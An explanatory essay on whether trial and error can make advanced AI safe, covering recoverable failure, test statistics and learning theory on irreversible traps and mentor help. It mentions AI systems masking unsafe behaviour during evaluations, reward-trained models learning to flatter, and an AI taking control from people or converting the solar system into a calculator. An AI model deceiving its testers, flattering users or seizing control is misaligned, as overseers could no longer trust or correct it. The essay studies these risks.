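# Iteration, recoverable failure and the number of tries in building safe advanced AI

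## What a try is and when a failure can be corrected

Engineers have made most technologies safe by iteration. They build something, put it to use, find out what goes wrong and change the design. Steam boilers, aircraft and medicines became safer largely this way, often after early versions had killed people. Artificial intelligence (AI) has so far developed in much the same way. Companies release a system, users and researchers find its faults, and the companies correct some of them in the next version.

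Some researchers doubt that AI developers will always be able to correct a failure and try again. If an AI system became capable enough to stop people from correcting it, a serious fault in that system might be impossible to fix. Others reply that many weaker systems would come first, and that designers would learn most of what they need to know from those systems' failures. Much of the disagreement is about how trial and error works in general, which an ordinary household product can illustrate.

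### The design loop

If a manufacturer's new toaster burns the bread and customers complain, an engineer might take one apart and find that the thermostat sits too far from the heating element, so the toaster switches off late. She moves the thermostat, and the firm sells the changed model. If the bread now comes out pale, she moves it again. Each complete build and run of a design is a *try*, and the cycle of trying, observing what goes wrong, finding the cause, changing the design and trying again is the *design loop*. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates dangerous technologies, describes the same cycle in public policy. Officials adopt a policy, watch its effects, correct what they dislike, then repeat the process.

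The loop works for toasters because of four easily overlooked conditions. The firm can try again because it has the money and customers for a second model. It survives the failure because the harm is only burnt bread. The fault is easy to see because the toaster smokes the first morning it is used. The lesson applies to the next model because that model will heat the same kind of bread in the same kind of kitchen.

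If any of these is missing, the loop slows or stops. A firm that spent everything on its first model learns why the bread burned but has no money left to use what it learned. A wiring fault that sets houses on fire may still teach the engineer something, but too late for the people who died in the fires. If the firm moves on to industrial ovens, only part of what it knows about thermostats will carry over. And if the toaster shed asbestos fibres, nobody would complain for decades. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, according to Morone and Woodhouse, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Damage builds up throughout the *detection lag*, the time between a failure and its discovery by someone able to correct it.

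Morone and Woodhouse name two conditions for trial and error to work well: the effects of an error must be mild enough to bear, and intelligible feedback must arrive fairly soon. These are the second and third of the four conditions in the toaster example. Both are matters of degree. The history of pesticides surprised Morone and Woodhouse, who had assumed that long delays and severe consequences would make trial and error unsuitable for toxic chemicals. Beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s. Entomologists confirmed it by enclosing a tree and its bees in a net and spraying as usual, and by the 1890s advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved a pesticide, leptophos, then quickly reversed itself when workers at the Texas plant that made it developed severe nervous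 disorders. The delay in feedback slowed the learning without preventing it, but workers were harmed in the meantime, and some rice fields in the Mississippi Valley still held enough arsenic from old sprays to spoil the crop.

### Irrecoverable for whom

A *recoverable failure* is one after which the designers can still repair the damage that matters and try again. An *irrecoverable failure* is one after which correction is no longer possible, though this definition is incomplete unless it specifies who has lost the ability to correct the failure.

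| What the failure ends | With toasters | With AI | Who can still try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device or version | A toaster burns out | A developer withdraws a faulty model | The same designers |
| A project | A recall kills the product line | A developer abandons a line of models | The company, with another project |
| A company | Lawsuits bankrupt the manufacturer | Lawsuits bankrupt the developer | Competitors, if they learn what happened |
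| Humanity's power to correct | No toaster can do this | AI systems take control from people for good | Nobody |

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, was irrecoverable for the wrecked reactor but recoverable for nuclear power. It was a financial disaster for the utility that owned the reactor. Morone and Woodhouse report that the average radiation dose to residents within fifty miles was less than 1 percent of what they receive from natural background sources in a year. Regulators went on to change operator training, control panels and emergency procedures across the industry.

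Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks in a similar way, by how many people they affect (one person, a local group or all of humankind) and whether those people could endure them. A risk that they could not endure is terminal, meaning that it kills them or cripples their prospects irreversibly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom calls risks that are both global and terminal existential risks. They would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One event can fall into different categories for different people. A world war fought with conventional weapons is endurable for humanity but terminal for many of the people and groups caught in it.

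Arguments about AI go wrong when they take evidence from one level and draw a conclusion about another. The loss of a space probe ends a project, but the agency can build another probe, so the loss by itself is poor evidence about failures that humanity could not correct. Conversely, aviation's record of learning from crashes shows that an industry can survive the loss of aircraft and passengers, but it is weak evidence about a failure that would kill everyone.

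### How developers build, test and release a language model

The AI systems in question are mostly language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time. Each contains a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict the next fragment from the text so far. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing. It predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment slightly more likely. After a great many adjustments, the network can write fluently, answer questions and produce computer code. Nobody has written these abilities down as rules, and a developer who finds a fault usually cannot point to the number that causes it, unlike the engineer, who could point to her thermostat.

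A network trained only in this way continues text, which doesn't make it a helpful assistant. One way to train it to be one is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it earns more of a numerical reward. Here, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second network (the reward model) to predict their choices. An algorithm then adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. The reward model replaces human judges, who could never read all the answers themselves, but it also picks up their weaknesses. People tend to like being agreed with, so a model trained on their choices can learn to flatter. Developers also use reinforcement learning with other rewards, such as whether code passes its tests.

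For a model's designers, one try is the training, testing and use of one version of it. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as trial and error, and a model may attempt millions of tasks in a single training run, but those attempts are all part of the same try.

Before release, the developer's staff and sometimes outside specialists measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers, and try to provoke it into misbehaving. After release, the developer watches how people use the model and can respond to a fault by changing its standing instructions, adding a filter, training it further or withdrawing it. This presumes that the model runs on machines the developer controls, because a developer that has published the network's numbers for anyone to download cannot call the copies back. *Iterative deployment*, the policy of releasing a series of gradually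 stronger systems in order to learn from their use, is the design loop applied to AI.

Developers hope the loop will produce *alignment*, which means that an AI system's aims and conduct are those its designers intended. In a test, developers can observe only the system's conduct under the test's conditions. A difference between those conditions and the conditions of use is called a *distribution shift*. One case is ALVINN, an early neural network that steered a van. It learned from examples of human driving, and since human drivers seldom stray far from their path, the examples did not show how to get back to it. If ALVINN drifted a little, it was in a situation it had not been trained for.

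Designers face the same difficulty. A *safe test* is a lower-stakes trial, whose failure would be recoverable, meant to show how a more dangerous trial would go. *Transfer* is the degree to which its lessons still hold when the stakes are real. A *critical try* is one whose failure would be irrecoverable, and doubts about transfer are a large part of the argument that the first critical try with advanced AI would have to go right. A separate worry is *problem-hiding*, in which correcting only the visible faults leaves hidden ones in place or selects for them.

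### The older debate over trial and error

In a letter dated 1 April 1979, days after the accident at Three Mile Island, the American political scientist Wildavsky defended trial and error against people who, as he saw it, would permit no trial without a guarantee against error (*Trial Without Error*, 1979). He argued that people who may not act without knowing the outcome can do nothing new, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He thought societies learn to be safe over time, since first models are rarely reliable and fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. He also argued that guarding against every conceivable danger is so expensive that small organisations drop out. The few large ones that remain all respond in the same way, which makes a surprise more likely to be catastrophic.

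Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed this into a general contrast between two strategies: anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, and resilience, which means coping with trouble after it appears and coming back in better shape. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he held that resilience is usually the better strategy. More precisely, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay by the sociologist Short (1990), he preferred anticipation only where people can both predict the change and know what to do about it. His view rested on what he called the rule of sacrifice, by which the stability of a whole depends on risk-taking in its parts, as when firms fail and the market adapts.

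The rule of sacrifice works as long as the failure of a part does not spread to the whole. Short points to this limit when he notes that backup systems help only if they fail independently, and that in large, tightly coupled systems they often do not. Wildavsky had already considered a similar problem in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, where Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagine conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system. They conclude that society would then "need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". This test depends on whether society could recover, whereas the 1988 test depends on whether it can predict the danger and knows the remedy. The two tests lead to opposite advice when a danger is both irrecoverable and hard to foresee, as people who fear advanced AI think it is.

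Short also argued that scientists discover many hazards only because somebody is already looking for them, and he doubted that public health monitoring would have grown as it did under the hands-off government that Wildavsky favoured. If he is right, finding faults depends partly on anticipation. He further objected that adding up benefits and harms across society ignores who bears the errors. Wildavsky's argument has nonetheless kept its appeal. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, drew on *Searching for Safety* in a post against California's SB 1047, a vetoed AI safety bill. AEI (2024) objected that the bill seemed to assume a government committee could choose the proper safety measures.

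Morone and Woodhouse took a position between the two strategies, based on American regulation of toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another), threats to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They asked why none of these had yet produced a catastrophe in the United States. They thought this was partly luck, and partly because some consequences had not arrived yet, but regulators had also found ways to limit the damage while they learned. Where errors are dangerous, their approach is to change the situation until trial and error becomes tolerable, rather than give it up. This means putting protections in place first if errors could be severe, and running controlled pilot programmes if causes are unclear. If feedback is slow, it means pursuing several designs at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium.

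The regulation of recombinant DNA research came closest to their ideal. In the mid-1970s the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest, including biological containment, so that an escaped organism would be unlikely to establish itself outside the laboratory. Researchers then ran worst-case experiments. As reassuring results came in, the Institutes relaxed the rules step by step and eventually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

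Nuclear power went less smoothly. Reactors grew until regulators could no longer count on the containment building to hold in the worst accident, and had to rely on preventing accidents instead. Testing could not settle the matter either, because a meltdown can take many courses and even several deliberate meltdowns would have shown only a few of them. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the technologies themselves, since the risks of gene splicing were easier to contain and to test. They concede that for the ozone layer and the climate, containment is impossible and only limited testing is practical. Their method is therefore strongest where failures can be contained, and I take the five cases as evidence that regulators can often contain them, but not that they always can.

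Bostrom starts with existential risks, where a failure cannot be corrected: "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience requires survivors who are free to act, and an existential disaster leaves none. Societies would have to foresee such dangers and pay for prevention in advance. His list of these risks includes a badly programmed *superintelligence*, an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

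A footnote in the same paper qualifies the claim. Nobody can learn from a meteor that destroys the species, but smaller meteors have struck the Earth, and they help scientists estimate how likely a large one is. Bostrom adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. For AI, the obvious counterparts to small meteors are weaker systems. But a small meteor differs from a large one mainly in size, and people disagree about whether the same is true of a weak AI system and a superintelligence.

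## What repeated trials and failure-free tests can show

Some of the disagreement over trial and error is about probability. It matters how many tries designers get, how many of their failures prevent further tries, and how much they can learn from a clean test record. The numbers in the first part of this section are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates of anybody's chances with AI.

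### Tries, and the failures that end them

Suppose each try at a design has a 20 percent chance of success, every failure is harmless, and the tries are independent. The chance that ten tries all fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.89. In general, if each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For any p above zero, this approaches 1 as N grows, so even a mediocre toaster designer will probably produce a good toaster if given enough tries.

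Now suppose that a share q of the failures is irrecoverable for the project, and that the designers can otherwise go on for as long as they like. A try succeeds with probability p and ends the project with probability (1 − p)q. Otherwise it fails harmlessly and the designers are back where they started, having lost only time. The chance that they eventually succeed is therefore the chance of success divided by the chance that a try ends the series either way:

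p / (p + (1 − p)q)

When p is 0.2, this gives 0.96 if one failure in a hundred is irrecoverable and 0.71 if one in ten is. If every failure is irrecoverable, it gives 0.20, the same as for a single try, because the designers never get a second one.

Real designers also learn from failures they survive. Suppose their chance of failure starts at 0.8 and halves after each one, to 0.4, then 0.2.

| Share of failures that are irrecoverable (q) | Eventual success without learning | Eventual success with learning |
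|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the middle row, learning removes more than half of the risk. Of the roughly 0.11 that remains, 0.08 is the probability that the first try ends the project (0.8 × 0.1). Faster learning would not reduce that 0.08, because the first try comes before anyone has learned anything. In the bottom row, there is only one try.

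Safe tests are a way to learn before the first critical try. Say the designers run five of them, and each would halve the chance that the critical try fails if its lesson carried over completely. They then face a risk of 0.8 × (1/2)^5, or 0.025. If only a fraction t of each lesson carries over, each test multiplies the risk by 1 − t/2 instead of 1/2, and the critical try fails with probability

0.8 × (1 − t/2)^5

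At t = 0.5 this is 0.19, and at t = 0.2 it is 0.47. With t at 0.2, designers would need 33 tests to reach the 0.025 that five tests achieved with full transfer. How large t would be for advanced AI is disputed.

This formula is favorable to the designers because it implies that they can make up for poor transfer by running more tests. More tests don't help with faults that cannot appear under safe conditions. If such faults account for 0.3 of the original 0.8 probability of failure, the critical try fails with probability at least 0.3, however many safe tests come before it.

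The model also treats tries as independent, although designers who work from the same mistaken idea tend to fail in the same way. Suppose their approach is equally likely to be one that works 40 percent of the time or one that never works. Their chance on the first try is still 20 percent, but their chance of succeeding within ten harmless tries is 0.50 instead of 0.89. The model also assumes that designers notice every failure, and it keeps q fixed even though a more capable system might do more damage when it fails. It stops at the first success, whereas a company that has built one safe AI system usually goes on to build a stronger one. Learning theorists have studied irreversible errors with fewer simplifications.

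### What a clean record shows

Nobody can look up p or q for a new technology. Designers usually have a test record, which often contains no failures of the most serious kinds. Statisticians can quickly estimate an upper limit on the failure rate from such a record with the *rule of three*. If a system fails in a fraction r of trials, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − r)^n. This falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n trials without a failure, one can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is about 1 in 100 after 300 trials. The confidence level means that if the true rate were above this limit, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or zero.

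Small samples therefore show very little. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent check of its central claim. By Navaie's interval, the true share of papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 28 percent. The rule of three gives a similar limit of 30 percent.

The best-known application is to self-driving cars. American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. That figure is three divided by the human death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

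That is the minimum, because it assumes that no one dies. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. An 80 percent chance of demonstrating a real improvement of 20 percent over human drivers would take more than 11 billion miles, or about five centuries of driving for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving before they sell the cars, and recommended simulations, pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

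Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives its total as 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. They had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death, about three where the company expected 58. Waymo still does not have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

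Waymo's driving has also involved a death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle, whose driver fled. The death counts even though the Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, because the human death rate also includes deaths that were not the driver's fault. With one death, Kalra and Paddock's formula for imperfect runs raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

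Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence about injuries but much weaker direct evidence about deaths. The injury record can still support an argument about deaths, since injurious and fatal crashes share many causes. An AI developer makes the same kind of inference when it counts minor misconduct in tests to judge how likely severe misconduct is. That inference depends on the assumption that minor and severe misconduct have common causes.

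### Finding the last fault

Safety-critical software has to meet far stricter limits than a human driver does. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once in ten billion hours. Ten copies running continuously would take more than 114,000 years, on average, to produce a single failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

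Software does not wear out, so its faults are there from the first day, and whether they cause a failure depends on the input. If a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives, then over n inputs it fails at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is the same formula as for repeated tries, but here the designer wants the event never to happen. Butler and Finelli calculated that a flight control system processing ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than about three inputs in a million billion to meet the standard.

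Butler and Finelli tested whether the design loop, in which engineers repair each fault as they find it, could reach the standard faster. They used data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. Extending that trend, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

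Extending a line through six points across eleven orders of magnitude is risky, and Butler and Finelli acknowledge that they assume a perfect fit. But the difficulty does not depend on the line. A fault triggered by one input in a hundred trillion takes about a hundred trillion inputs to find. Each repair leaves the rarer faults behind, so finding the next one takes longer as the product improves. Testing faster than real time helps, but not enough. Finding the last bug in a slow system that receives one input a minute would still take between 19 and 66 years at a thousand times its normal speed.

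Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a thousand inputs, independently, a majority fails about three times in a million. But if even one in a hundred of each version's failures is shared by all three, those shared failures alone occur ten times in a million, more than three times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and that others' experiments with multiple versions gave reason to doubt it. A similar doubt applies to using one AI model to check another when developers trained both on much the same text.

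Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered the other evidence that engineers can offer before a system goes into use, including good development practice. Each kind had limits, and even combined they often fell several orders of magnitude short of what some real applications required. Society could then deploy such a system with limited confidence, refuse to deploy it, or openly accept a lower standard at first. Littlewood and Strigini thought people should debate the last option as a political question about acceptable risk, and not overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

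*"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011) found the original paper's message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the test set-up could be trusted and whether the *oracle*, the procedure that decides if an answer is correct, made mistakes. Many readers had credited the original paper with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, below which no failure rate could be demonstrated. It had never claimed one, and the 2011 paper called the idea that one limit applies to all systems absurd.

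Their reason is that the limit depends on what else the engineers know. For a nuclear protection system of a few lines of code, a proof might give good grounds to believe that the system has no faults, which no amount of failure-free running could do. The toaster engineer, too, trusts her repair mainly because she understands how heat reaches the thermostat. Developers of language models have much less such knowledge, so they have to rely more on counting failure-free trials, and the objections to that method apply more strongly to them.

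### When the tests do not resemble use

All these bounds assume that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Strigini stated this assumption for the RAND calculation in a message that Jones quotes in a 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Given that assumption, Strigini thought the conclusion was right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident.

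A failure limit calculated from tests applies only to the conditions tested. For example, a developer runs 3,000 trials without a failure, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Unknown to the developer, the system always fails in one unusual situation, which comes up once in 10,000 trials on average. The tests had a 74 percent chance of missing it. If customers encounter that situation once in every 100 uses, the system fails ten times as often as the limit allows. More trials of the same kind would lower the limit for the test conditions but would not show how often customers encounter the situation.

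Waymo's figures have the same restriction. They cover selected American cities, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) points out that the comparison excludes motorways and these cities get practically no snow. Averages can also hide differences between places. In its own study of 50 million Waymo miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found 68 percent fewer crashes overall than among human drivers but, as Clubic reports, 4 percent more in Austin.

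Retraining a model after a failure also creates a problem because, strictly speaking, the retrained model is a new system with no test record. A developer that finds and fixes failures faster therefore makes its test records out of date faster. The old trials still provide some evidence if the change was small and its effects are well understood, but that evidence then depends on the developer's understanding of the change, which has to be justified separately.

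Unlike a car, a language model may behave differently because it is being tested. Navaie warns that an advanced model may mask unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so a pass could be a sign of deception. If a model can tell tests from use and acts on the difference, a test does not measure how the model behaves in use, even if it copies the conditions of use in every other respect. Navaie also argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system, because the range of possible inputs and outputs is effectively unlimited.

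### Rare failures in a system used millions of times

A failure rate that sounds negligible may still produce many failures in a popular product. If a model misbehaves once in a million uses on average, the probability of at least one failure in a million uses is 0.63, and a hundred million uses would produce about a hundred failures. Running 10,000 trials without a failure before release would show only that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000, which allows for up to about 30,000 failures in a hundred million uses. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues on such grounds that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. He adds that a model able to copy itself could spread a single failure to many other systems, and that competition may favour systems whose behaviour drifts from what their designers wanted. He concedes that many applications do not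 need perfect behaviour.

Heavy use also exposes rare faults, an advantage this argument leaves out. A fault that appears once in a million uses would escape almost any test before release, but it will appear within a day or two in a model used a million times a day, and the developer can then repair it. This is a large part of the case for iterative deployment. Whether the advantage outweighs the danger depends on q. Among the hundred failures from a hundred million uses, the chance of at least one irrecoverable failure is 1 percent if one failure in 10,000 is irrecoverable, and 63 percent if one in a hundred is.

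This calculation again treats failures as independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. When a hundred failures are spread over a month, the developer has a chance to act after the first. But if all the copies encounter the same trigger on the same afternoon, the developer has no time to correct anything before the rest fail, even though the average failure rate may be no higher.

Writers on AI safety often look to aviation for a standard. American regulators use a design target for commercial aircraft of less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing through operation alone that an aircraft meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Navaie cites the target as an analogy, to support the principle that a safety claim needs stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible the possible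 failure is. Navaie declines to adopt the number itself for AI, because alignment researchers have no accident statistics, no well-defined list of ways to fail and no reason to expect systems to stay the same.

The principle seems right, but it does not specify how much evidence a developer needs. Kalra and Paddock could calculate how many miles driverless cars would have to be tested because Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year and officials record the deaths, which gives a human fatality rate to beat. There is no comparable record for failures that would leave nobody able to correct them.

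## Learning when an error cannot be undone

Learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies what a program can learn from experience and how quickly. The arithmetic of tries treats each try as one event, but learning theorists model every decision the learner makes. Almost all of their guarantees assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. A few theorists have dropped this assumption, and they find that a learner relying only on its own experience has no guarantee of doing well.

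### Regret and recovery

Theorists usually describe the learner's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state, the learner (or *agent*) picks an action and collects a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For a cleaning robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions its possible movements, and the reward the dirt it picks up. If the robot can fall down a staircase but not climb it, the bottom of the staircase is a *trap*, a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can collect.

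A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Regret* is the reward that a reference policy, usually the best one, would earn on average, minus what the agent earns. An agent that is still learning will make mistakes, so theorists ask only that regret grow more slowly than the number of steps. If regret grows as the square root of the number of steps, it is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, so the average regret per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

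A robot stuck at the foot of the stairs loses the same amount at every step, so its average loss never falls to zero. Theorists have mostly avoided this problem through their choice of assumptions or measures. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others assume that somebody puts it back at the start after each episode, as in a video game. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from wherever it has ended up, and by that measure the stuck robot may perform perfectly. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that algorithms with such guarantees across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not during surgery.

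### Heaven or Hell

Theorists need some assumption of this kind. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other to a state that gives a reward of 0, and the agent can never leave either state. It does not know which action leads to which state.

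Suppose the agent picks the first of the two actions with probability p. If that action leads to Heaven, the agent's expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)(T − 1). If it leads to Hell, the expected regret is p(T − 1). These sum to T − 1, so for any p, the expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the two worlds. Over 1,000 steps that is about 500. More computing power would not help, because the agent has no evidence before it chooses and cannot act on what it learns afterwards.

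Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that careful exploration only postpones disaster for agents with a very ambitious guarantee. Such an agent must eventually act as well as its situation allows in every environment that a computer could simulate. It can never permanently give up an action, because in one of those environments the next attempt would bring the highest reward forever, and nothing the agent has observed rules that environment out. It therefore keeps trying everything, including actions that could destroy it. If each such attempt has at least some fixed chance of being fatal, one of them eventually will be.

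The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever. It also allows that the agent may avoid destruction by becoming incapacitated, meaning that it could no longer destroy itself even if it tried. Agents with weaker guarantees can avoid both outcomes. An agent that weighs the likely gain from exploring against the likely loss may eventually stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable, though it may then never discover something good. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

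### Asking a mentor

Kosoy argues that only prior knowledge can keep an agent out of traps. For any task that people can already do, somebody has that knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the machine. One solution is to let the agent ask a person, here called a *mentor*, to show what they would do in the current situation.

A mentor is not enough to solve the problem, however. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. They proved that, in general, an agent that does not keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

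Two conditions together make a guarantee possible, but neither is enough alone. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The second, *local generalization*, is that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. If an agent in state s copies what the mentor did in state s′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between s and s′, where L is a fixed number. For example, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray and a 3.1-millimetre one probably call for the same treatment.

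The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in an environment with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first reduction starts with a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and learns the right answer after every prediction. If it learns the answer at only about k randomly chosen steps out of T, the bound on its mistakes rises by a factor of roughly T/k.

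The second reduction adds the condition that the agent follows its prediction only if the current state is within a small distance ε of one where the mentor demonstrated that same action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. By local generalization, each remaining mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

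The third reduction does not change the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent with such a small added risk in every environment of this kind seldom strays from the states the mentor would have reached, and so earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its regret relative to the mentor is at most T + 1 times the added risk.

The bounds depend on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The proof sets k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Up to constants and logarithms, the agent makes T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, and multiplying by ε gives an added risk of T^(−1/(2n+2)), which vanishes as T grows. Multiplying again by T gives a regret of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the number of questions has the same bound. Both grow more slowly than T, but only slightly more slowly when n is large.

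| Dimensions (n) | Limit on the number of questions | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3 percent | 10^8 |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 32 percent | 10^24 |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53 percent | 10^44 |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 93 percent | 10^404 |

These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might ask far less often. The agent must ask so often because it starts with no knowledge and needs demonstrations from across the whole state space. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples would help considerably. They also point out that Ortner and Ryabko, who assumed that every error is recoverable, had earlier derived a bound with the same exponent. The high bounds therefore seem to come more from the size of the state space than from the traps.

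Kosoy's earlier agent avoids this by assuming finitely many states, actions and hypotheses about the world. It acts without help only when the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent has not yet discarded. If the agent plans over a horizon of roughly H steps, its regret grows as H^(3/4) and its requests for help as H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 requests. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action at least occasionally, but the agent can still end up outperforming it. With finitely many states, the agent can eventually ask about each one, but a real agent hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice.

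Cohen and colleagues built an agent called Mentee that defers to its mentor when it expects to learn a lot by doing so. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20 percent chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred on about 7 percent of steps and scored higher than both its mentor and three agents that kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee's guarantee covers many more kinds of environment than Kosoy's, but it is weaker because Mentee, though it explores safely, may still destroy itself while acting on a mistaken belief.

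### Whether a mentor could guide advanced AI

A doctor can supervise a surgical robot because doctors know how to operate. But much of the appeal of advanced AI is that it might do things nobody can do, and Kosoy's argument that people already have the knowledge fails for those tasks. The 2025 guarantee does not fill this gap, because it measures the agent's regret against what its mentor would have done. An agent that enters Hell has no regret if its mentor would have entered too.

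A mentor who demonstrates has an easier job than a supervisor who approves or vetoes an agent's proposals. Cohen and colleagues observe that people may avoid a dangerous series of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even though they would not recognise the danger. Demonstrations could therefore keep an agent safe where a veto would not. But an agent that copies a person in every unfamiliar situation is only as capable as that person in those situations, and competition would put pressure on developers to let it act alone.

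The agent must also recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. The 2025 proof assumes that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly, and experiments suggest that this is hard even in simple settings. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes his group's tests with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask an expert for help, but several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that was stuck for a while was likely to ask. This worked only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and an agent that did something irreversible in its first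 seconds would not have asked in time.

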